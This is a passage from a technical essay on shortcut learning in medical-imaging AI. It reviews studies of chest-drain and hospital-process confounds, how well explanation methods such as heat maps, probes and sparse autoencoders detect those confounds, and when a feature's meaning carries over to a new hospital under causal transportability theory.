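| Munich, final version | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.877 | 0.84 |

Nobody has tested these forecasts, and they depend on the two hospitals differing only in treatment policy. But the formula does reproduce the Munich systems' overall scores from their two subgroup scores.

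Pneumothorax size is an unlikely alternative explanation. Larger pneumothoraces are easier to see, and doctors might have put tubes in the patients who had them, but in the Munich data the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of patients with tubes and 41% of those without. The earlier version also completely failed to distinguish untreated cases from patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax.

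The final version was trained on images in which people had outlined the collapsed lung. In the previous section's example, graph pruning kept the edge of the lung and discarded the drain. The outlines similarly encourage a network to use the lung rather than the drain, without anyone removing drains from the images. The difference between the two groups of cases fell from 0.166 in the earlier version to 0.061 in the final one. However, the earlier version already had outlines for 47% of its positive images, and the final one also added training data from other clinics, including a small amount from the Munich hospital. Either the additional outlines or the new data could have contributed to the reduction.

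The NIH figures are less consistent. If 80% of cases had a drain, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report, the formula gives an overall AUROC of 0.91 rather than 0.87. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used different annotations of NIH images and found drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a pneumothorax. For shares in that range, the formula gives about 0.85. The two studies used different samples, but a hospital using the formula would need a reliable count of cases with drains.

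Treatment policy also can't explain every loss of accuracy. CheXNet, a network trained on NIH images, had an AUROC of 0.889 for pneumothorax in its original evaluation. Rueckel and colleagues report that established networks, including CheXNet, reached at most 0.778 in Munich, where most cases also had tubes. They attribute the drop to sicker patients, poorer images from mobile machines and tubes in patients without a pneumothorax. In the diagram, these differences appear as S arrows pointing at several variables. Still, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet's performance rose with the share of cases that had a tube, as the formula implies.

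Olesen and colleagues used the drain shortcut to explain an earlier finding that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, drains appeared in 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax and 14.7% of women without one. They reasoned that a model relying on drains would treat the sexes differently. When they balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in men and women, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the difference was zero, but it agrees with what they expected from an arrow from sex to drain in the causal diagram.

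They also found a possible shortcut for detecting atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. Among patients without the condition, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the group where the model did worst and 10% of those from the group where it did best. This is only a correlation in a few hundred images, labelled by non-experts, and they didn't test what happens when the cables are removed.

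### How the hospital handled the patient

Shortcuts can also arise from decisions about care that leave no visible object like a drain. A patient who has fallen and can't walk may go to a different department from a patient with chronic hip pain, and have an X-ray on a different machine:

fracture → symptoms → care process → image  
fracture → image  
S → care process

In medical imaging, the care process includes the department, the scanner and the urgency of the request. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, its models could identify the scanner almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority fairly well (0.79). They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78,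 while a model that used only the care-process variables reached 0.89.

To find out whether the image model was detecting fractures or these other variables, they paired each image of a fracture with an image of a similar patient without one. The more variables they matched, the worse the model did:

| Matched variables | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and falls | 0.67 |
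| All patient and care-process variables | 0.52 |

Matching creates a sample in which these variables carry almost no information about fractures. On that sample, the model scored close to chance (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone, as some researchers do, would not have revealed the problem.

But this model had little chance of learning what a fracture looks like. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarized the result in ten numbers. The scanner predicted eight of those ten numbers better than any other variable they examined. The training set contained only 572 images with fractures.

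Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model that another group had trained at a hospital in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on a random test set and stayed at 0.99 after matching. The Adelaide group had first located the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution. They also had more fractures to learn from, more carefully checked labels, and patients from the emergency department only. Badgeley and colleagues didn't test these differences separately. They had fewer variables for matching, so the model could still be using a hidden shortcut, and they tested each model only on images from its own institution.

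A model that passes a test for shortcuts can still be unsafe. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues compared an Adelaide-trained model with radiologists, tested it on images from Stanford, and looked for unusual errors. MobiHealthNews reported that the algorithm outperformed the radiologists but made mistakes that would prevent its safe use.

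### Who the patients were

Networks can recognize a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and these traits may also be correlated with disease. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether removing such shortcuts at one hospital makes a model fairer at others. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on a collection from Boston, varying the task, the trait, the training algorithm and its settings, and tested them on five other collections. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often a model missed disease. For some tasks, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

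Within the Boston data, models whose internal features revealed more about a trait tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations as high as 0.82. This correlation doesn't show that the models used the trait. Several training algorithms reduced these gaps without much loss of overall accuracy.

These improvements in fairness didn't reliably carry over to data from outside Boston. Across the 16 combinations of task and trait, models with higher AUROC in Boston consistently had higher AUROC elsewhere. But in five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. The fairness correlations ranged from 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, to −0.50, for gaps by sex and race in detecting pneumothorax.

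A selection diagram helps to narrow down the reasons. Suppose that traits influence both disease and image, and that hospitals differ only in who comes in and how common the disease is in each group:

trait → disease → image → score  
trait → image  
S → trait, S → disease

Disease and trait together d-separate the score from S, so at a fixed threshold each group's rate of missed disease, and therefore the fairness gap, would be the same at every hospital. The gap changed, so S must also affect something else, such as image acquisition, the appearance of the disease or the labels, unless the threshold caused the change. Yang and colleagues describe choosing the threshold separately for each dataset when they calculated error rates.

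In one example, a model trained on CheXpert to recognize X-rays with no abnormality had almost no fairness gap on that dataset. On the Boston images, the rate at which it called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men. A developer looking only at the CheXpert data couldn't have seen this difference.

Removing information about traits still helped on average. Fairness gaps in other collections were smaller when Yang and colleagues chose the models whose features revealed the least about a trait than when they chose the models that had been fairest in Boston. They warn against doing this everywhere, because a trait can be a cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer.

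### Models that kept their accuracy

Later COVID-19 models did better at new hospitals when their training data came from many hospitals that supplied both positive and negative cases. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres. They tested them on other patients from the same database, on 11,204 X-rays from a hospital trust in Leeds that had contributed nothing to the training, and on 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain:

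| Test images | AUROC, range of ten models | AUROC, best model | Share of cases the best model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| British training database | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 | 69% |
| Leeds | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78 | 65% |
| Granada | 0.59–0.71 | 0.71 | 30% |

The models' scores held up in Leeds, though none came close to the perfect score that Ben Ahmed and colleagues saw on familiar collections. The models may still have relied partly on shortcuts, since some of the negative images dated from before the pandemic and a network might recognize older images. When Harkness and colleagues removed patients known to have other kinds of pneumonia from a subset of the Leeds data, the best model's AUROC rose to 0.88. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from confusing similar diseases, as radiologists also do.

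The results from Granada are harder to interpret. The best model's AUROC fell by only 0.07, but at the same threshold it caught fewer than half as many of the cases. The model had kept much of its ability to rank patients, but its scores had shifted. The labels also differed. In the British data, an image counted as positive if the patient tested positive between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it, whereas the Spanish hospital used a 24-hour window. The Spanish researchers had also selected and cropped the images by hand. Harkness and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in labels limits what this comparison can show about international use.

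CT and MRI models show a similar pattern. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of such models published since 2022 and found a median AUC loss of about 0.03 on external data. But a model for neck fractures that correctly cleared 94% of patients without a fracture in its original test cleared only 70% in a group of older trauma patients. It still caught about 85% of fractures. Developers can often correct a shift in scores by choosing a new threshold, but they may miss the shift if AUC changes little.

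These six studies can't show what is typical. Only four reported AUCs for both settings, and Suleman and colleagues describe one study of the nose and throat as a test for prostate cancer, so the details in their review need checking against the original studies. They cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Losses that large are therefore common, though most of the algorithms lost less.

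Training on data from several hospitals seems to help, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The CT and MRI models that lost the least performance tended to be trained on data from many centres, but they also differed in task and design. A multiple sclerosis model offers a more direct comparison, though of training methods rather than numbers of hospitals. Its external AUC was 0.836 with ordinary training and 0.933 when its developers added artificial lesions to the training images.

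Most of the shortcut studies above tested networks built for a single task, and the best known date from 2019 to 2021. Hospitals can now use general vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such models can have good average accuracy but fail badly on particular diagnoses, including pneumothorax, which is a problem even if the hospital stays the same. The scanner tests described earlier showed that newer models also retain information about where an image came from, so shortcuts are still possible, but this doesn't establish that the models rely on that information.

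### Predictions made before and after the results

None of the shortcut studies described here reports drawing a selection diagram before testing its models. The diagrams above for drains and hip fractures are reconstructions made after the results were known. A radiologist discovered the drain problem by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. A chest doctor could have drawn the arrow from disease to drain beforehand, but could also have listed cables, printed text, posture and many other possible shortcuts.

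The COVID-19 studies came closer to a prediction. DeGrave and colleagues could see from how researchers had assembled the data that almost any difference between the collections would reveal the label, and the mixed dataset behaved as this reasoning implies. But both they and Ben Ahmed and colleagues expected the Valencia data to cause much less trouble. In terms of the diagram, they nearly made the mistake of deleting the arrow from S to acquisition because the images came from the same region.

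Olesen and colleagues made the clearest successful prediction. They used a shortcut that others had already found, chest drains, to explain a difference between men and women, then checked whether balancing the data for drains would remove the difference. They were testing a consequence of a known arrow in the causal diagram, so their success doesn't show that anyone could have found the arrow in advance.

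A selection diagram can show which relations are unsafe to rely on, but even a better diagram wouldn't show whether a particular network relies on them. That requires examining or testing the network. For the two hip-fracture models, the same diagram fits both hospitals and allows the care process to be a shortcut in both. When researchers controlled for the care process, the Mount Sinai model's performance disappeared, while the Adelaide model's didn't change.

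Predicting failures is also too easy a standard. A diagram with an arrow from S to every variable allows for every failure, but gives no reason to expect the British COVID-19 models to work in Leeds. To show that the diagrams are useful, researchers would have to specify before the test which arrows are missing, and the features expected to be stable because of those missing arrows would have to keep working.

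## Can explanations show that a model relies on a shortcut?

Matching patients, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures, can expose a shortcut only if the hospital recorded the cue. Explanation methods examine the model itself. To test these methods, researchers need models with a known shortcut, so they either plant one in the training images or use a well-documented one such as the chest drain.

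### Heat maps of planted shortcuts

Most heat maps start from a gradient. If s(x) is the model's score for a diagnosis and x_i is the brightness of one pixel, then ∂s/∂x_i measures how fast the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. Colouring each pixel by the size of this number gives the simplest map. Several common methods modify it:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the image with random noise added.
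- Integrated gradients averages them over a series of images running from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies by how much the pixel changed along the way.
- Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, which makes the map sharper.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarser.

A saliency map highlights a location, and an analyst still has to work out which variable that location represents. In an X-ray of a treated pneumothorax, the drain may cross the edge of the collapsed lung, so a bright area there could mean that the model is using the drain or the lung edge. Other cues, such as a scanner's noise or contrast, affect the whole image and have no specific location.

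Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three kinds of shortcut: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. In one task, a model sorted hand X-rays by bone age, and the researchers pasted the tag "MGH" onto the training images of children who hadn't reached puberty. They confirmed that the model relied on the tag by adding it to images the model had put in other classes. The model switched to the pre-puberty class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for models that didn't rely on the tag.

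Next, they made heat maps of tagged images and compared each with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for hand X-rays and for a task on dog breeds:

| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
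| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Every method highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but the maps also highlighted it when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal for the model that ignored the tag. *Feature salience* (2026), which experimented with watermarks and image lightness, suggests this happens because explanations follow how conspicuous something is, not how informative it is for the task. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

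An analyst who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, so Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of model on untagged images. For three of the four methods, the maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an analyst with a single model has no second map to compare, and neither map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods can detect unknown shortcuts. Both papers could be right, since the explanations may contain information that a person looking at one map can't use.

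The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. For a classifier with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants knew about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only for participants who knew what to look for and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how a class score responds to a concept the user defines with examples.

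This need for a prior suspicion is less of a problem for someone with a selection diagram, because the variables that S points at, and their effects on the image, give a list of possible shortcuts to test. Analysts can also search without a list. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that clusters the heat maps of many images to reveal the different strategies a model uses.

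### Comparing maps across a dataset

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace the reading of individual maps with a statistical comparison. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model concentrates on the same parts of the image as a model that predicts a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex:

1. Take the model under test, and train two others: one for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one that predicts sex.
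2. Divide every heat map into regions and rank them by their average value.
3. Take each region's median rank across the test images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Subtract from the tested model's ranking, and from the sex model's, whatever the balanced model's ranking predicts. Then correlate the remainders.

The last step is necessary because two chest X-ray models may both legitimately rely on the lungs. The resulting partial correlation measures only the similarity that the balanced model doesn't explain.

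In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 10,000 CheXpert images to detect fluid around the lungs. All but 25 of the 5,000 images of women showed fluid, while only 25 of the 5,000 images of men did. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another, depending on how they divided the images. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero. The ordinary correlation, calculated without step 4, barely changed.

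OSCAR can also map the regions that contribute most to the correlation. For a model that used gender to predict hair colour in photographs of faces, these included the lower part of the face. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of such regions and increased that of task-related regions, which raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. For the chest X-ray models, the regions were spread across the image, perhaps partly because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. The same repair raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% for one design and slightly lowered it for the other, so locating a shortcut is much less useful when the shortcut is diffuse.

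The method needs labels for the suspected attribute and images that line up with one another, and any faults in the heat maps carry over to its results. It also averages over the dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that heat-map audits can miss cues that change position or appear in only some images.

### Changing one finding in an X-ray

Edited images give more direct evidence about what affects a model's output. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a written prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The tool combines a generator of artificial chest X-rays with a general method for modifying images. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them, and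 Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two.

They then took X-rays with no reported abnormality, made six versions of each, adding one finding to each version, and ran them through four existing models. A model that recognizes each disease by its own signs should raise its prediction for the added finding and change the others little. In all four models, the other predictions changed too. In Ark+, the model where they changed least, adding a lung mass still raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another model, ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points when the tool added something else.

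Such a result shows that the edit affected the output, but the edit may have changed more than the prompt specified. In causal diagram terms, the analyst wants to set one variable and leave the rest alone, but RoentMod often set two. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show other findings, so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart could be correct. An enlarged heart doesn't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia, but Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may also leave changes too subtle for people to see.

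*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) notes that an edited image can satisfy the request while altering another finding or moving a medical device. It restricts edits to part of the image, which could reduce this problem.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real NIH images and edited versions of them. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on the real images in internal tests, and 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings on outside collections. This suggests that the edits exposed a weakness that matters at other hospitals, although the extra training images could have helped in other ways. However, the new model tended to underestimate the chance of one disease when another was present, because each edited image had only one added finding.

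### What a probe can and cannot establish

A linear probe predicts a property of the image from h, the activity at one layer. It learns weights W and b, and a function g converts Wh + b into the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that information a probe can read may just be left over from earlier processing.

Pedersen and colleagues used probes to look for real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They used 17 probes to predict disease, rather than shortcuts such as drains or scanners, and examined how confident the predictions were at each depth in the model. In earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, small local marks had raised confidence in late layers, while noise spread across the image had raised it in early layers.

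For pneumothorax in NIH images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks and then rose, as it had for local marks. But confidence should also rise late if the network recognizes the disease itself, which can occupy a small part of the image. Among patients without the disease, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Confidence here means distance from 50% in either direction, so the probe could have been more certain that these patients did not have it.

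The AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. If each figure compares sick and healthy patients within the same group, they all have the same drain status, so the drain can't have helped the model tell them apart, and the small gap is weak evidence about whether the model relies on the shortcut. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye, three were labeled "no drain" but showed one.

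In PadChest, a Spanish collection, confidence for pneumothorax rose early, as expected if the probes were using scanner noise. But the test set contained only four pneumothorax cases from one of the two scanners, and that scanner's images also had a letter R in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the curves can't show whether the shortcut was diffuse or local.

Even a probe trained to predict the suspected cue can't show that the model uses it. Achara and colleagues trained probes to predict sex from the features of their chest X-ray models. For one network design, the probes scored almost the same on a model that had learned the sex shortcut (AUC 0.924) and one trained on balanced data (AUC 0.909), although the balanced model was much more accurate for its worst-performing group. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) similarly found that the amount of demographic information a medical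 model encoded didn't predict how much its disease predictions depended on that information.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Shortcut or Overlap?* describes methods that remove enough age information from a model's features to reduce a linear probe to chance, but a small nonlinear network could still predict age from every model's features, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.80. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) notes that a probe's score also depends on the dataset used for the evaluation, so it could change at another hospital even if the network stays the same.

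*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends testing for reliance by changing the suspected cue while preserving the clinical content. In a pathology example it cites, researchers altered a model's features to hide the source hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease predictions evidently needed little of the hidden hospital information.

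### Naming features with sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that the analyst has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate features. An encoder computes the features h from an activation x, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The version described earlier keeps most features at zero with the penalty λ‖h‖₁. Another lets σ keep only the k largest entries, as Fel and colleagues did with 64 of their 12,288 features. The autoencoder in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* adds up the rebuilding error for nested lists of features, using the first m₁, then the first m₂, and so on:

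L = Σ_j ‖x − x̂(first m_j features)‖² + α L_aux

The last term discourages features from going unused. Rebuilding the activation from short lists as well as long ones is meant to keep one concept from splitting into many features.

The penalty λ‖h‖₁ can favour merging two concepts that always occur together. Suppose a network represents a drain and the disease by perpendicular unit vectors d and p, and every relevant activation is d + p. Two unit-length features reconstruct this activation perfectly with a penalty of 2λ, while one merged unit-length feature does so with a penalty of √2λ, about 1.41λ. Fel and colleagues reduced this risk by training on small patches of each image, because a drain and a lung edge often fall in different patches.

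Many features have no clear name. In the radiology model, only 288 of 16,384 features (1.8%) had a description that reliably predicted when the feature would be active. Changing individual features to control the model's reports had mixed success. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. A few features can therefore carry most of the useful information, but their names may still be wrong.

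Fel and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick out the shortcut features in the pneumothorax classifier. For each of the 120 features, they showed it the five training X-rays on which the feature was strongest. They first explained the drain shortcut and asked about tubes and lines, which produced the list of 24 features described earlier. They then asked, without mentioning drains, for any cue that wasn't itself evidence of the disease. This produced a list of 38, including features for heart-monitor leads and image borders. Only 18 features were on both lists. Six that the language model had identified as tubes under the first prompt were missing from the second list, although medical devices also counted as spurious under the second prompt.

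Because nobody had independent labels for the 120 features, these counts aren't detection rates. Fel and colleagues instead tested whether the lists could repair the classifier. They used the selected features to sort X-rays into those with and without the suspected cue, and found the direction v in the network's activity that separated the two groups. Then they retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on it:

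loss + λ E[(∇s(z) · v)²]

Here z is the network's activity and ∇s(z) · v measures how much the score changes along the direction v. For a linear classifier, the penalty is zero exactly when the classifier ignores that direction. With eight directions instead of one, several versions raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to at least the 56.0% achieved by training on balanced data. The eight directions also covered almost all of the direction that Fel and colleagues computed from drain labels.

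This is good evidence that the lists captured the drain shortcut as a whole, but it doesn't show that each feature had the right name. The process also depended partly on drain labels, which Fel and colleagues had used to balance the 600 X-rays from which they computed the directions, and to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy in validation. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. All the images came from CheXpert, so the study has no external test.

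Removing a single feature may have little effect even if the feature is named correctly. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing one feature throughout an image lowered the score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average. Masking parts of the image lowered it much more. The evidence was spread over many features and locations.

### An attention head that reads corner text

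A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads control how much each patch contributes to the next layer's representation of the others. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads of one such network and found one that concentrated heavily on text in the corner of chest X-rays. It gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre in 123 of 200 COVID-19 images (62%) and in 79% of 200 NIH images.

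To check that the text was responsible, they filled in the corner with matching background. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others (0.99). This shows that the text affects the head, but not that it affects a diagnosis.

They tested the effect on diagnosis by disabling the same head in a network that others had trained to classify chest X-rays:

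| Heads disabled | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

If the classifier had used these heads to read the text, disabling them should have changed more predictions in the images where the first head concentrated on the corner, but it didn't. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, so testing the outputs misses a real shortcut. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that doesn't use the text. Filling in the corner and measuring the change in diagnosis would help decide between these explanations. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test, swapping markers between X-rays, and found a large effect on the output.

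The head also appeared in a network trained only on everyday photographs, where it can't have learned that a hospital's text predicts disease. It may just respond to high contrast. Further training on 200 X-rays left its behaviour almost unchanged, so the head could supply a shortcut to a classifier, but the study doesn't show that any classifier used it. The NIH comparison covers attention, not diagnostic accuracy.

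### A location, a correlation or an effect

These methods provide different kinds of evidence, and only some of it concerns the model's output:

| Method | What the analyst gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A location, based on the effect of tiny pixel changes | It highlights a cue that the model ignores |
| OSCAR | A location and a correlation with a suspected attribute | The cue is diffuse, or the heat maps are poor |
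| Edited image | An effect on the output | The edit changes something else as well |
| Probe | A correlation between internal activity and a property | The model doesn't use the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Candidate features, named by correlation | The name is wrong, or covers two concepts |
| Disabling a component | An effect on the output | Other components carry the same information |

To add a model's score to a causal diagram, an analyst must draw an arrow to the score from each cue that affects it. A location or a correlation can suggest an arrow, but the analyst needs an effect on the output to justify it. For a chest drain, the analyst could find a feature that responds to drains, then remove the drain from the image and check whether the predicted probability of pneumothorax falls. If it doesn't, the feature may still track drains, but the analyst has no evidence that the drain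 affects the score.

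## When does a feature's meaning carry over to a new setting?

A feature's name is a claim about how a number inside a network relates to something in the world. Pearl and Bareinboim's definitions are enough to work out when such a claim should hold at another hospital, although they didn't write their theory for this purpose. The conditions given here for encoding, reading and use are derived from those definitions and are not a published theorem.

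### Concept, image, feature and output

Let K be the concept in the feature's name, such as a collapsed lung, X the image and h the feature. C stands for everything else that shapes the image, such as drains and the patient's position. R is the rest of the network's activity at the same layer as h. The diagram is:

K → C, K → X, C → X  
X → h, X → R  
h → score, R → score

The last two lines describe the network. If both hospitals run it with the same weights, no S arrow points at h, R or the score, so the same image gives the same value of h in both places:

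P(h | x) = P*(h | x)

S arrows can point only at K, C and X, so they affect only which images arrive and how the concept appears in them. (If the second hospital retrains the network on its own images, S points at the network too, and the feature is effectively a new one.)

### Encoding, reading and use

People who ask what a feature means may have any of three quantities in mind:

- Encoding is P(h | K), how the feature responds when the concept is present or absent.
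- Reading is P(K | h), what someone who sees the feature's value can conclude about the patient.
- Use is the average effect of setting the feature on the output, such as E[score | do(h = 1)] − E[score | do(h = 0)].

Encoding and reading both describe how well a feature tracks its concept, but one can change without the other.

Encoding is the same at both hospitals if K d-separates h from S. This condition usually holds when the hospitals differ in prevalence, because conditioning on K blocks the path S → K → X → h. It fails with a new scanner, because S → X → h stays open, and with a new treatment policy, which acts through C. These paths matter only if the feature responds to whatever changed. If an analyst has shown that a feature does not respond to drains, they can remove the path from drains to h from the diagram, and treatment policy no longer threatens the encoding.

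A difference in prevalence can still prevent a feature's meaning from carrying over if something else affects both the disease and the image. Suppose that age does, and that the feature responds partly to signs of age. Because K is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path S → K ← age → X → h. As a result, patients with the disease may be older at one hospital than at the other.

If S points at C but not at X, and no hidden causes interfere, encoding has a transport formula:

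P*(h | K) = Σ_c P(h | K, c) P*(c | K)

The first factor comes from the source hospital. The second describes patients at the new hospital and may already be in that hospital's records.

Reading is much more fragile, because it is guaranteed to carry over only if h d-separates K from S. An arrow from S to K connects the two directly. An arrow from S to C or X also connects them, because the image is a collider between the disease and the hospital, and conditioning on h, an effect of the image, opens the path. So every S arrow in this diagram can change the reading. A feature that never made a mistake would be an exception, but d-separation can't show this because it ignores the functions behind the arrows. If the encoding is stable, Bayes' rule gives the new reading from the new prevalence.

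Reading K from a feature isn't safe in a causal task either. If K is a label that a radiologist assigns by looking at the image, conditioning on the whole image would block the path from a change in the patient mix to K. The feature is only one number computed from that image, so conditioning on it usually leaves that path partly open.

For use, we remove the arrows into h, as in the test for S-admissibility. The path S → X → R → score remains, so the average effect may change. But R is S-admissible, and setting h doesn't alter other activity at the same layer, which gives:

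P*(score | do(h)) = Σ_r P(score | do(h), r) P*(r)

Suppose that switching feature h on raises the score by 3 points when another feature, for a frontal view, is active, and by 1 point otherwise. If 90% of images at the first hospital are frontal, the average effect there is 2.8 points. If 40% of images at the second hospital are frontal, the average effect there is 1.8 points. In a linear final layer, the effect of h doesn't depend on other features, so it is the same everywhere.

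The formula needs images from the new hospital but no diagnoses. A developer who has those images doesn't need the formula, because they can easily set h while the network processes the images and record the effect on the score. Transportability theory normally assumes that nobody can experiment in the target setting, but here the developer can experiment on the network, though not on patients.

### The drain feature at two hospitals

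Suppose a feature equals 1 when a chest drain is visible and 0 otherwise, and an analyst has named it "pneumothorax". At hospital A, 5% of patients have a pneumothorax. Drains are visible in 90% of those patients and 2% of the others. Hospital B is identical except that it takes most X-rays before treatment, so only 10% of its pneumothorax patients have a visible drain.

Among 1,000 patients at A, 50 have the disease and 45 of these have a drain, as do 19 of the other 950. The feature is therefore active in 64 patients, and 45 of them (70%) have a pneumothorax. At B, it is active in 5 patients with the disease and 19 without, so only 5 of 24 (21%) have it. The last column of this table adds a hospital C, which treats patients as A does but has a prevalence of 1%:

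| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Encoding, P(h = 1 ∣ K = 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Reading, P(K = 1 ∣ h = 1) | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

At hospital B, the feature's encoding and reading both collapse. At hospital C, the encoding is intact, but the reading still falls by more than half. With a linear final layer, the feature's use is the same at all three hospitals.

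An analyst who had named the feature "chest drain" would not have this problem, because its encoding and reading for drains are perfect everywhere. A more realistic detector would make some errors, and then even a correct name wouldn't guarantee a stable reading. If the feature responds to 95% of images with a drain and 1% of images without one at both A and B, its encoding of drains is stable, but an active feature indicates a real drain 87% of the time at A and 70% at B, because drains are rarer at B.

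The analyst could have forecast the failure at B without images from B. The feature depends only on drains, so its encoding of pneumothorax at B equals the rate of visible drains among patients there with the disease. But to make this forecast, the analyst would need to know how the feature responds to a pneumothorax without a drain, and can't learn that from a training set like that of Fel and colleagues.

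### Matching the claim to the evidence

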